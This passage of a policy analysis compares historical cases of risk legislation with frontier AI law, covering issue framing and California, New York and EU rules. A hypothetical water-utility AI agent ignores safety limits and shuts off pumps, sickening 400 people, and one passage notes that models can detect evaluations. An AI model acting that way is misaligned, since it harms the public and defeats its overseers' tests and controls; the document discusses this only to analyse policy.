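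The ozone hole therefore became known after the spray-can bans and the first treaty, but before the binding cuts. How much it contributed to those cuts is uncertain. Aircraft measurements tying the hole to chlorine came out two weeks after the agreement on the cuts was signed. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the hole had not influenced the talks, though it is hard to believe that negotiators ignored it. The hole belongs somewhere in the middle of DeLeo and colleagues' continuum between indicators and focusing events, because ozone measurements changed alarmingly fast but the hole injured no identifiable person.

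DuPont, the largest CFC maker, resisted controls for over a decade before backing international limits in September 1986. American companies had lost most of their spray-can market at home, while European rivals had kept theirs. An environmental group was also suing to make the EPA regulate the remaining uses, which could have left American firms under strict rules that foreign firms did not face. A treaty would bind foreign firms too, and DuPont believed it could sell substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them.

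### Britain's embryo law

In 1978 an Englishwoman gave birth to the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. The technique made it possible to experiment on human embryos, which no British law covered. In 1982 the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock, with members from medicine, law, theology and social work.

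In 1984 the Warnock committee recommended a licensing authority for fertility treatment and embryo research, and a criminal ban on keeping an embryo alive in the laboratory beyond 14 days. At about that age the first structure of the future body appears, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. Three members opposed any research on embryos. But scientists could follow a limit in days and inspectors could check it, whatever they thought about when life begins.

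Parliament took another six years to act, and MPs initially backed a ban. In February 1985 they voted 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell, a veteran backbencher, that would have stopped embryo research altogether. The bill ran out of time because opponents used up its debating time. The vote gave scientists a strong reason to want a law that permitted their work under licence. That same year, medical bodies set up a voluntary licensing authority, and researchers and patients formed a group to lobby MPs.

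In April 1990, the government gave MPs a free vote on whether to allow or ban embryo research, and they voted 364 to 193 to allow it. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law that November. The committee had supplied a proposal that survived six years of argument, though the Powell bill probably did more to make scientists campaign for it.

### The year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might read "00" as 1900. Engineers disagreed about how much would break, but everyone knew the deadline. Legislators could not credibly argue for waiting until the evidence improved, because a law passed after December 31, 1999, would come too late to prevent the failures.

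Congress passed two main laws on the Year 2000 computer problem. The first, in October 1998, encouraged companies to share what they knew by limiting how their honest statements about their readiness could be used in court. The second, in July 1999, gave companies up to 90 days to respond and make repairs before a lawsuit over a date failure could go ahead, and capped some damages. President Clinton had threatened to veto an earlier version of the second law. The final text passed the House 404 to 24 and the Senate 81 to 18.

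Neither law required a private company to fix its computers, so neither would count as binding law in the sense used here. Congress could rely on companies to make repairs because a bank whose systems failed would be the first to suffer. A frontier AI developer has less reason to prevent a harm that would fall mostly on strangers.

Only scattered computer failures occurred on January 1, 2000. People have argued since then about whether the repairs worked or the danger was exaggerated. DeLeo describes this difficulty in judging any preparation.

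### The recombinant DNA bills of 1977

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that an altered bacterium could escape and spread disease. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues to pause the riskiest experiments, and in February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, turned these into guidelines in June 1976. Laboratories that broke them could lose their NIH grants, but companies without grants could ignore them.

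Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977, mostly to extend the guidelines to industry. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a new national commission with the power to license laboratories. At first, many biologists could accept some federal law, partly because it might override local rules such as those Cambridge, Massachusetts, had imposed on research at Harvard and MIT.

Scientists turned against legislation over the summer of 1977. Specialists who met that June concluded that the weakened bacterium used in most experiments could not realistically cause an epidemic. Scientists lobbied Congress with that finding and warned that a commission would slow research and be hard to undo. Kennedy dropped his bill in the autumn, and none of the others became law. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines the following year, and companies mostly followed them voluntarily.

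The guidelines on genetic engineering had made a law much less urgent by covering most of the laboratories then doing the work. No accident exposed the gap between guidelines and law, whereas after Chernobyl diplomats used voluntary guidelines as the first draft of two treaties. Evidence from 1977 onwards also suggested that genetic engineering was less dangerous than people had feared. When a bill stalls because the danger appears smaller, government has not necessarily failed.

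### Tobacco and climate change

Evidence that smoking was deadly grew stronger for decades while cigarettes remained lightly regulated. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recounts that in 1954 an American Cancer Society study found a 52 percent higher death rate among smokers. Tobacco companies had confirmed the harm in their own research. Yet one executive wrote, "Doubt is our product," and the companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty and for research bodies that would call for more study.

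In 1964 the US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer. Two years later, cigarette packs had to carry a single line warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had lobbied for that wording and against stronger proposals, including a South Dakota bill for a skull and crossbones. The weaker federal rule then overrode the states' plans. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 states and territories, agreeing to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration broad power over tobacco until 2009, 45 years after the Surgeon General's report.

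The oil industry's knowledge of climate change followed a similar course. In 1968 a study for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby group, linked carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil researchers later made warming projections that the California Report rates as 63 to 83 percent accurate, but the company publicly called such projections speculative. In 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down the risk, six months after an engineer told its private task force that warming could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

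From these cases, the California Report argues that governments should require transparency and have independent experts check what companies claim. It does not assume that AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies. Independent assessment would probably have made the tobacco and oil companies' deception harder, but it is doubtful that this would have produced strong laws, because governments already had good evidence from other sources. The Surgeon General's report on smoking was independent and famous, yet Congress required only a one-line warning on cigarette packets. Scientific advisers warned President Johnson about carbon dioxide in 1965. By 2006, a British government review had estimated that unchecked warming would cost at least 5 percent of the world's output a year, compared with about 1 percent for cutting emissions. The American climate bill still failed four years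 later.

The California Report recounts that researchers were describing serious internet security weaknesses by the 1970s, when the network was small and the government still ran it. In 1988 a student's self-copying program infected between 5 and 10 percent of all connected machines within a day. The student was convicted, but policymakers left the weaknesses in place, and they became much harder to fix once millions of people and businesses depended on the network. Seat belts are the more hopeful example. The federal government required them in new cars in 1968, nine years after Volvo introduced the modern design, but 65 percent of Americans polled in 1984 still opposed laws requiring people to wear them. The California Report notes that AI is developing too fast for a debate of that length.

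### What separates the two groups

The table compares the main cases on five conditions that might explain the results. The entries are judgments that a historian of any one case would want to qualify.

| Case | Indicator that few disputed? | Fixed date? | Trusted expert body? | Affordable alternative? | Did those facing regulation want a rule? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Only after 1985 | No | Yes | Yes for spray cans, expected for other uses | Yes, from 1986 | Bans, then treaties |
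| Embryo research | No | No | Yes | Research under licence | Yes, to avoid a ban | Law after 12 years |
| Year 2000 | No | Yes | Not needed | Costly repairs | Yes, for protection from lawsuits | Two laws with few duties |
| Avian flu | Yes | No | Yes | Vaccines and planning | Yes, for protection from lawsuits | Two preparedness laws |
| Recombinant DNA | No | No | Yes | Voluntary guidelines | At first, then no | No law |
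| Tobacco | Yes, but industry disputed it | No | Yes | No | Only a weak one | Weak label, strong law decades later |
| US emissions cap | Yes, but industry disputed it | No | Yes | Expensive at the time | Mostly no | No law |

Trusted expert bodies don't explain why some laws passed and others stalled, since laws on tobacco and climate change stalled even though both had excellent ones. Measurable harm doesn't explain it either, because lung cancer deaths were as easy to count as bird flu cases. But no industry stood to lose by admitting that bird flu was dangerous. A fixed date clearly helps, though few risks have one.

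The column on those facing regulation fits the results best. Wherever a law passed fairly smoothly, those it regulated got something from it, such as a licence to continue, protection from lawsuits or a limit on their competitors. This also helps explain why the laws were modest. The pattern is only a reasonable guess, because it comes from seven cases that are well known partly because of how they ended. The Clean Air Act is a counterexample, since public demand in 1970 was strong enough that its sponsors did not need to concede anything to industry.

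### Which conditions frontier AI meets

Frontier AI has plenty of measurements, but none works like a count of flu cases, which records infections that have already happened. In June 2025 the California Report called methods for evaluating models "nascent and ad hoc". It also cited OpenAI's April 2025 statement that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Models have become far more capable since then. A rising score on a test of dangerous knowledge is a real warning, but it measures what a model could do, so opponents can always dispute whether harm will follow. A reassuring score may also be misleading, because the California Report cites evidence that models can often detect when they are being tested. Developers hold much of the best information, as tobacco and oil companies did.

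The California Report summarises expert estimates of when AI will cause harm on the scale of a whole society, which range from within months to decades away. Without a fixed date, a legislator who wants to wait can always cite the longer estimate.

Expert bodies have already reported on AI risks. The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drew on 96 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. It describes the evidence and leaves the choice of law to governments. The closest equivalent to the Warnock committee is the group behind the California Report, which set out principles but did not back any bill. California enacted a frontier AI law about three months after the group's final report. A bill was already under discussion and the governor had asked for the advice, so the report may have influenced the law's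 content more than its passage.

Whether there is an affordable alternative depends on what a law requires. Publishing a safety framework costs a leading developer little if it already has one. Holding back a dangerous model could leave the developer without its main product, and nobody sells a harmless substitute with the same abilities. Disclosure laws therefore resemble the spray-can bans, while laws that could stop a release are closer to the emissions cap.

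Frontier AI most clearly meets the condition that developers want a single rule. Companies that operate under separate laws in California, New York and the EU have good reason to want one national standard in the United States, much as DuPont preferred a treaty to rules that bound only American firms. Their support could help a federal bill pass. The ozone treaty set a limit that governments later tightened, but the cigarette labeling law gave tobacco companies a mild national rule and kept states from requiring a stronger one.

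## How the framing of AI risk changes who supports a law

The cigarette labelling law treated smoking as a choice that adults could make once they knew the danger. With the same medical evidence, Congress could have described cigarettes as a poison sold by companies that knew its effects, and a one-line warning would then have been hard to defend.

A frame is a description of an issue that identifies the problem, who caused it and what should be done. A policy image is the understanding of an issue shared by most people who deal with it. Advocates offer competing frames, hoping theirs will become the policy image. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991), the proposal for their book on punctuated equilibrium, uses nuclear power as an example. In 1955 Americans believed nuclear power would make electricity "too cheap to meter", but two decades later they were just as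 sure that it was dangerous.

Changing how people see an issue also changes who takes part. In the textbook chapter *Punctuated Equilibrium*, Cairney (2011) explains that a small circle of officials and interest groups can keep control of an issue by presenting it as technical, dull or already solved, which gives outsiders little reason to get involved. AI safety will stay with developers and a few specialists if people see it as a question of how to score model tests, but parents will expect to be heard once the question is what chatbots tell teenagers.

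### One incident and several bills

The political scientist Deborah Stone studied the part of a frame that assigns blame, which she called a causal story. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Developing Causal Stories*, another textbook chapter, summarises her four types. In an accidental story, the harm is bad luck, as in a hurricane. In an intentional story, somebody knowingly caused the harm, as when cigarette makers kept selling after seeing the evidence. In a mechanical story, the harm comes from a machine, or from a person who follows instructions like one. In an inadvertent story, people acted deliberately but did not mean to cause the harm. Stone counted carelessness as inadvertent, so this type includes negligence.

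Suppose a water company uses an AI agent to cut its electricity bill. One weekend the agent switches off the pumps that keep up the pressure in the pipes, dirty water seeps in, and 400 people fall ill. People who call this an accident point to a storm that damaged a sensor that Friday. On their view, nobody could have foreseen the combination, so the legislature pays for bottled water and spare sensors.

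Framing a harm as intentional means blaming someone for it. If investigators find that a hacker instructed the agent, legislators will probably raise the penalties for computer crime, which places no new burden on AI developers. If leaked emails instead show that the developer had watched the agent ignore safety limits in testing and sold it anyway, a bill might make such sales a crime.

Lawyers for the people who fell ill will more likely allege negligence. The developer never tested the agent on pumps, and the water company left nobody on duty. The resulting bill requires testing before sale and makes it easier for victims to sue. Each company will say the other was careless, and whether the law regulates the firms that build AI or the firms that use it depends on which company is found to be at fault.

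An engineer might tell a mechanical story, in which the agent lowered the bill because its designers had rewarded it for doing so. The remedy would be a rule on what agents may control. AI doesn't fit this type neatly, because Stone was describing things that "have no will of their own". People who worry about loss of control think an advanced system could pursue aims that nobody gave it. They tend to conclude that developers should not build such a system until they know how to control it.

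All of these accounts of the weekend could be partly true at once. Investigators can rule some of them out, but legislators still have to choose which of the remaining causes to address.

### The frames in use

Eight frames are common in debates about AI law. The table shows typical users and remedies, though many people use several frames at once.

| Frame | Who uses it | Allies it can gain | Remedy it implies |
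|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | ControlAI, the protest group PauseAI, some prominent AI scientists | Politicians willing to back a drastic measure | A ban or international moratorium on superintelligence |
| Loss of control | AI safety researchers | Other scientists, technical agencies | Testing before release, power to stop a model |
| National security | Defence and intelligence officials | Conservatives who distrust most regulation | Government testing, protection of models from theft |
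| Child protection | Parents' groups, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal | Religious conservatives, teachers, state prosecutors | Age limits, bans on companion chatbots for minors |
| Jobs | Unions, Senator Sanders | Workers who expect to be replaced, populists in both parties | Retraining, income support, limits on automation |
| Consumer safety | Consumer and civil rights groups | Lawyers who represent injured people | Disclosure, product testing, liability |
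| Competition with China | Defence hawks, some AI companies | Both parties in Congress | Export controls, research money, or fewer rules for American firms |
| Innovation | Technology companies and investors | Small businesses, free-market conservatives | Research funding, training, light regulation |

Competition with China is the least predictable of these framings. It may lead a senator to support strict security rules for American AI companies, for fear that China will steal their models, or to oppose any new rules, for fear that China will build better ones.

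Companies have had many chances to promote the frames that suit them. In *A Thematic Analysis of the 2023-2024 Oversight of AI Hearings*, Leach (2026) studied a series of Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearings and found that participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. They used accounts of AI's past and future to support particular kinds of regulation, and described the alternatives as anything from infeasible to anti-American. The analysis depends on Leach's reading of the transcripts and can't show that the testimony changed a senator's mind.

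Governments also change how they frame AI. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. The US government later renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain kept its institute's work on severe risks but changed "Safety" in the name to "Security", a word that appeals more to defence ministries.

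Allies can also be a political liability. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, gives the example of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which endorsed California's S.B. 1047. Opponents could easily portray the union as wanting to slow AI down for its own members' benefit. He thinks something similar happened in Europe, where safety advocates wanted the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose models and ended up defending the whole act alongside groups that were unpopular with industry and the right.

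### What gets a legislator's attention

In late 2021 the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran an experiment on almost every state legislator in the United States. Working with an AI think tank, they sent each of about 7,300 legislative offices one of six emails, chosen at random, inviting them to a webinar on AI. Some emails told a story, some offered expert information with a fact sheet, and some only described the think tank. Each type came in two versions, one about economic and international competition and the other about ethics. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) gives two examples of the stories, one about the race with China and the other about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error.

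The researchers measured engagement by counting clicks on the links, webinar registrations and attendance. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, the journal article on the experiment, reports that expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the plain email and stories raised it by 34 percent. These are relative increases, so if 100 offices in a group had responded to the plain email, about 128 would have responded to expert information and 134 to a story. That difference is too small to show that stories work better. The ethical and economic versions did equally well in both parties.

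Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions responded more, as did states that had not yet passed an AI law. Advocates can apply these results, for example by bringing both a case and a fact sheet, but clicks are weak evidence of how legislators would vote. The experiment also took place a year before ChatGPT's release and didn't cover extinction or loss of control.

### Ethics in the mission statement

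Officials can emphasise a frame without proposing policies that match it. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) coded the problems, solutions, events and statistics in 63 AI strategy documents that the US government published or collected between 2016 and 2020. Officials mentioned ethics strikingly often for technology policy, especially in statements of general aims. But nearly all the events and statistics they cited concerned the economy or rivalry with other countries, and most of their proposals were for measures such as research funding, shared data and a larger technical workforce.

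Privacy and transparency did better than fairness or inequality. Schiff suggests that officials believed engineers could fix the first two, whereas reducing inequality would have required changes that many Americans oppose. Officials also tended to recast ethical aims as economic ones. For example, they argued that consumers would use AI more if it were trustworthy.

The documents predate both the current models and most official concern about catastrophic risk, but they still illustrate Kingdon's point that a problem needs a workable proposal. A frontier AI advocate who persuades a department to mention loss of control in its strategy still has to propose something the department can do.

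### Does Congress follow the public?

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) used Twitter to test whether how the public talks about AI spreads to Congress. He collected about 4.9 million public messages on AI from 2017 to 2019 and 1,477 from members of Congress, and sorted them by frame. Members of Congress mentioned ethics in 28 percent of their messages, compared with 5 percent for the public. For innovation, the shares were 28 percent for Congress and 19 percent for the public.

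One of his methods, vector autoregression, asks whether past public attention helps to predict what Congress does next, after allowing for what Congress was already doing. With a single time lag, the part of the model that concerns Congress is

C(t) = a + b·C(t−1) + c·P(t−1) + e(t)

C(t) is the number of messages from Congress in period t, P(t−1) is the number from the public in the previous period, a is a constant and e(t) is the unexplained variation. If c is clearly above zero, public attention tends to come before congressional attention.

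Public attention to AI in general predicted later attention in Congress, as did public attention to innovation, but public discussion of ethics did not. Members of Congress may listen to voters mainly when voters talk about growth. Or they may already have been discussing ethics much more than the public, which left less for the public to add. The numbers are also small, with 413 congressional messages on ethics over three years, or fewer than three a week. Schiff warns that the method gives only limited evidence of causation, and notes that an "AI safety" frame became prominent after the period he studied.

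### How state AI bills became partisan

Some frames appeal to both parties until a bill becomes specific. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) combines a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states, taken in late 2021 and early 2022, with a study of how three states passed AI laws. In the survey, 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, but 67 percent of Democrats wanted formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Only about 2 percent of invited legislators took part, so the percentages are rough.

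Idaho's 2019 law concerned software that predicts whether a defendant will misbehave if released before trial. The original bill required proof that such tools were free of racial bias. Opponents denied there was a problem, so the Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, changed his argument. He said nobody could see how the software weighed each factor, and amended the bill to require public access to that information instead. The amended bill passed unanimously.

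Chaney also had help from the American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail. Its members lose business when courts release people without bail, and the software made such releases easier. Jacobson and colleagues conclude that an industry threatened by AI can lead Republicans to support regulation and is often better at lobbying than new AI companies.

In 2019, members of both parties in Illinois voted to require employers to tell job applicants when AI would assess their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment that required certain employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity, even though the amendment contained no penalties.

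Colorado shows that a strict rule can still attract support from both parties. Ten insurance associations opposed its 2021 bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and it passed on a party-line vote. In 2022 the state restricted facial recognition in schools and policing, and several Republicans who had fought the insurance bill voted for the restrictions. Racial bias was one of several concerns this time, six academics testified in favour, and only two witnesses opposed the bill. Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for attaching a new issue to whichever policy area has the most favourable politics. Covering schools as well as police moved the debate away from the parties' usual positions on crime.

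The study covers only laws that passed, so it can't show how often the same tactics failed. It also raises a doubt about early agreement on AI, because Democrats may accept a disclosure rule as a step toward stricter regulation, while Republicans may accept it to avoid stricter regulation. The frontier AI laws in California and New York rely heavily on disclosure, so their passage doesn't show that a majority supports stronger powers. The federal proposals of December 2026 would let the government block dangerous models, so they will be a better test of whether presenting AI as a security risk can win Republican support for strict regulation.

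### The dispute over extinction

Advocates who agree that AI could kill everyone disagree about whether to make that their main argument. Those against doing so think the idea is too remote and too large for most people to act on. In March 2026 the British research group Social Change Lab published a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, who read about different harms from AI and then said what they were willing to do about them. On the trial's index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. The Seismic Foundation, which surveys opinion on AI, found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years, while campaigners talked about it more.

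The other side thinks vagueness does more damage. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a 2025 essay that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so if an advocate sounds embarrassed by the danger, an official will find it embarrassing too. The strongest evidence for this view is that more than 100 British parliamentarians signed ControlAI's statement on extinction.

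The two sides are partly measuring different things. The trial asked members of the public to read a text on their own, whereas ControlAI spoke with legislators who had already agreed to meet and could ask questions. A frame that draws few people to a march may still persuade a peer with a background in defence. The Seismic surveys are weak evidence either way, because the concern they measured may have fallen as people got used to AI products.

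The frames also lead to different requests. Someone who accepts the extinction argument has a reason to support a ban on superintelligence, which the British government has refused, but someone worried about data centres' water use has no particular reason to support either a ban or a testing law. Comparing frames is most useful when the request stays the same. An experiment could, for example, ask randomly chosen legislators to back one testing bill and vary only the reason given. No published experiment appears to have done this with extinction as one of the reasons.

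In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk from AI made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This makes one long-standing objection to the extinction frame look weak, which is that talk of distant catastrophe distracts people from harms that AI is already causing.

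### Whether early warnings cost advocates credibility

Leicht objects instead that advocates raised the alarm too soon. In 2023 and 2024, many of them used the example of AI-assisted pathogens to make the danger vivid for officials. He says that careful caveats got lost in short meetings and news reports, and that advocates lost credibility when later studies suggested the biological risk was still limited. He doesn't deny that the risks are real.

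If a warning loses its caveat, the advocates who gave it could lose more credibility when the predicted harm doesn't occur. Suppose an official thinks the advocates and their critics are equally likely to be right. The advocates say there is a 10 percent chance of an AI-assisted attack within two years, the critics say there is almost none, and two years pass without an attack. By Bayes' rule, the official's confidence in the advocates should fall only from 50 to 47 percent. If the official remembers the warning as a 90 percent chance, that confidence should fall to 9 percent.

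Leicht names no official who lost trust in this way and cites no evidence for the claim. But research from the time partly supports him. In January 2024 the research organisation RAND found that AI chatbots made no significant difference to the quality of teams' attack plans, and OpenAI found at most a mild benefit from GPT-4.

Evidence since then has strengthened the advocates' case. In April 2025, researchers published a test of practical virology on which an OpenAI model outscored 94 percent of the expert virologists who took it. The following month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. OpenAI had given a similar warning about its own models.

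Laboratory work is harder for AI to help with than a written test. Between June and August 2025, the research group Active Site gave 153 novices tasks resembling the steps needed to make a virus. Of those who could use AI, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The models in that trial are far behind those of late 2026. The early warnings therefore look premature for the models of 2023 but reasonable as forecasts.

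Lawmakers kept listening, and there is little sign that biological warnings became a liability in general. California enacted a frontier AI law within a year, though it was much milder than S.B. 1047, and New York followed. Leicht had expected S.B. 1047's opponents to be more effective against the next safety bill. Every state bill in CSIS's comparison covers weapons, and the British government is still funding AI biosecurity. Some officials may well have become more sceptical, but nobody has surveyed them on this.

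He proposed that advocates instead concentrate on building government institutes that could gain expertise without making enemies. The American institute survived the change of president, but its renaming suggests that avoiding regulation did not keep it out of politics.

### Broad support and low priority

In the Quinnipiac poll, 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails, but Quinnipiac didn't ask what they would give up to get them. Gallup came closer to asking this in 2025, when 80 percent favoured rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found 89 percent support for an independent regulator with enforcement powers.

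None of these results shows that AI would decide many votes. Gallup also asks Americans to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list. Through 2025, usually about 1 percent or less named technology of any kind. AI has been in the news much more since then, so the share may have risen, but 90 percent of people can support a law even if only 1 percent consider its subject the most important problem. If 90 of 100 voters want an AI safety law but only one would change sides over it, a senator who blocks the law risks one vote, and may gain more than that from advertising paid for by the law's opponents.

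Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared American opinion with policy outcomes on 1,779 questions and concluded in 2014 that the preferences of average citizens had almost no independent effect on policy. Other scholars dispute the extent of this, partly because average and wealthy Americans usually want the same things. But the finding is a reason to be cautious about arguing that a law will pass because polls show support for it.

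Many Americans care enough about data centres to act against them. In a Gallup poll of May 2026, seven in ten opposed having one near their community. More than 800 local groups in 49 states were fighting such projects that year, over water, noise and electricity bills. In 2025, opponents held up more than $156 billion of planned construction. A petition in a small Pennsylvania town drew over 1,800 signatures and ended the project there, while PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. Signing a petition takes less effort than marching, but the town was also far smaller than London.

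The residents wanted a local board to refuse a building permit for a data centre, and many of them succeeded. A refusal may move the data centre to another county, but it places no legal duty on the company training a model there.

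## Which body decides: states, Congress, the EU and the White House

A venue is a body with authority to decide an issue, such as a local building permit board, a committee, an agency, a court or a legislature. Baumgartner and Jones argued in their 1993 book that venues and policy images tend to change together, because each venue has its own members, rules and habits of thought. An agriculture committee will probably treat pesticides as a matter of harvests, while a health committee will think first of poisoning. A group that keeps losing in one venue may try to move the issue to another, which is called venue shopping.

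### Shopping for a venue or using the only one open

In a 2000 article on European migration policy, the political scientist Virginie Guiraudon described how officials deliberately changed where policy was made. By the early 1980s, interior ministry officials who wanted tighter border controls faced resistance from domestic courts that protected migrants' rights and from other ministries with different priorities. To avoid this resistance, they began working with their counterparts in other European countries through intergovernmental groups they helped to create. Judges, parliaments and migrants' organisations had little influence in those groups.

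Sarah Pralle's 2003 study of forest campaigners in British Columbia found that environmental groups came to target foreign timber buyers partly by experiment, and that their habits and resources shaped the choice as much as any plan did. The province owned most of the forest and worked closely with the timber companies. After years of protests and failed negotiations, the groups threatened foreign buyers of Canadian wood with boycotts. The buyers had no power over Canadian law, but the provincial government would notice if they cancelled orders.

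Venue shopping, strictly defined, means choosing between at least two bodies that would realistically consider an issue, based on what each is expected to decide. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's frontier AI bills, could introduce a bill only in California. The national groups that supported him had more choice in theory, but Congress was not close to passing anything.

CSIS notes that Yoshua Bengio publicly supported S.B. 1047 and, shortly after Newsom vetoed it, started work as a chair of the group drafting the EU's code for advanced models. The timing was a coincidence. The EU announced his appointment the day after the veto, so officials must have arranged it while the bill was still pending.

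Advocates who went to the states because Congress would not act should welcome a federal law about as strong as the state laws, but those who went because states would give them stricter rules have a reason to resist one.

### What California asked for in 2024

S.B. 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of at least $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors, report incidents within 72 hours and be able to shut a model down completely. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

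Before the legislature passed his bill in August 2024, Wiener dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. These concessions softened Anthropic's position but not that of OpenAI, which told him that the federal government should set the rules on this subject. Several Democratic members of Congress from California urged a veto.

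Newsom objected to the bill's content. He said it applied strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). He also warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. But he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. His veto therefore left room for a different California bill, and the expert report he commissioned gave Wiener guidance on what that bill could contain.

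### What S.B. 53 and the RAISE Act gave up

In January 2025 Wiener introduced S.B. 53, a modest bill on whistleblowers and public computing resources. He expanded it in July, a few weeks after the experts published their final report, and Newsom signed it on September 29. Under the law, large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. According to Governor Newsom's office (2025), the law also creates a channel for companies and the public to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, protects whistleblowers, and sets civil penalties that the attorney general can enforce. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

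S.B. 53 did not revive the shutdown requirement or the duties on computing companies. Wiener added mandatory outside evaluation in July, but legislators removed it before the final vote, leaving a requirement that developers disclose whether they had used outside evaluators. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the loss of safety and liability provisions to lobbying by the technology industry. But S.B. 53 was the first of these state bills to name loss of control as a risk that developers must address.

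New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed the legislature in June 2025, before California enacted S.B. 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the amendments brought it close to S.B. 53. The final text omits the outside evaluation and whistleblower protections that were in an early version. Legislators also dropped a ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's, and created an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers.

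Both states ended up covering nearly the same models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations by developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. There may be very few of these. CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that, as of May 2026, only three models had crossed the compute threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Developers rarely disclose how much compute they use for training, so the true number could be higher.

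States can pass more than disclosure laws. In 2026, the Illinois legislature approved S.B. 315, a frontier AI bill that requires outside evaluation. California and New York had both considered the same requirement and dropped it, so whether a state adopts one seems to depend on its politics at the time rather than on any limit to what states can do.

### California's audit laws of 2026

California returned to outside evaluation in a different form on September 9, 2026, when Newsom signed S.B. 813 and A.B. 1405. Under S.B. 813, the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to designate "independent verification organizations" that will assess AI models and systems, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). A California State Assembly committee analysis describes these organizations as "effectively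 super-auditors" that can judge whether a system exceeds the legal minimum. A.B. 1405 requires the same agency to set up a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers.

Neither S.B. 813 nor A.B. 1405 makes a developer submit a model for assessment. The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote S.B. 813, calls it a voluntary framework, and A.B. 1405 regulates auditors. Neither is binding law in the sense used here, though both could make a later mandate easier to pass by increasing the number of people qualified to assess models. S.B. 813 was also scaled back before it was signed. *SB 813*, a page on the bill tracker FastDemocracy, shows that the Senate passed it 31 to 7 in January under a title that promised a new state commission on AI standards and safety. The signed version gives the job to an existing agency.

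OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California would be adding its own standards while national and international ones were still being developed. The two may have disagreed because the laws would cost a leading developer little at first but might become a model for other states.

No AI catastrophe preceded any of these laws. Newsom signed the audit bills during a week of public alarm about AI, which may have helped, but the Senate had voted on S.B. 813 more than seven months earlier. S.B. 53 had a returning sponsor, a governor who had said what was wrong with the last attempt, and a text that most large developers could accept.

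### How ChatGPT changed the EU's bill

In April 2021, the European Commission proposed an AI Act that would regulate AI systems according to their use. A company selling software to screen job applicants or control a power station would have strict duties, while one selling a spam filter would have almost none. The proposal had no specific rules for models that could do all of these things. If a bank used such a model to assess loans, the rules would apply to the lending system but might not cover the company that had trained the model.

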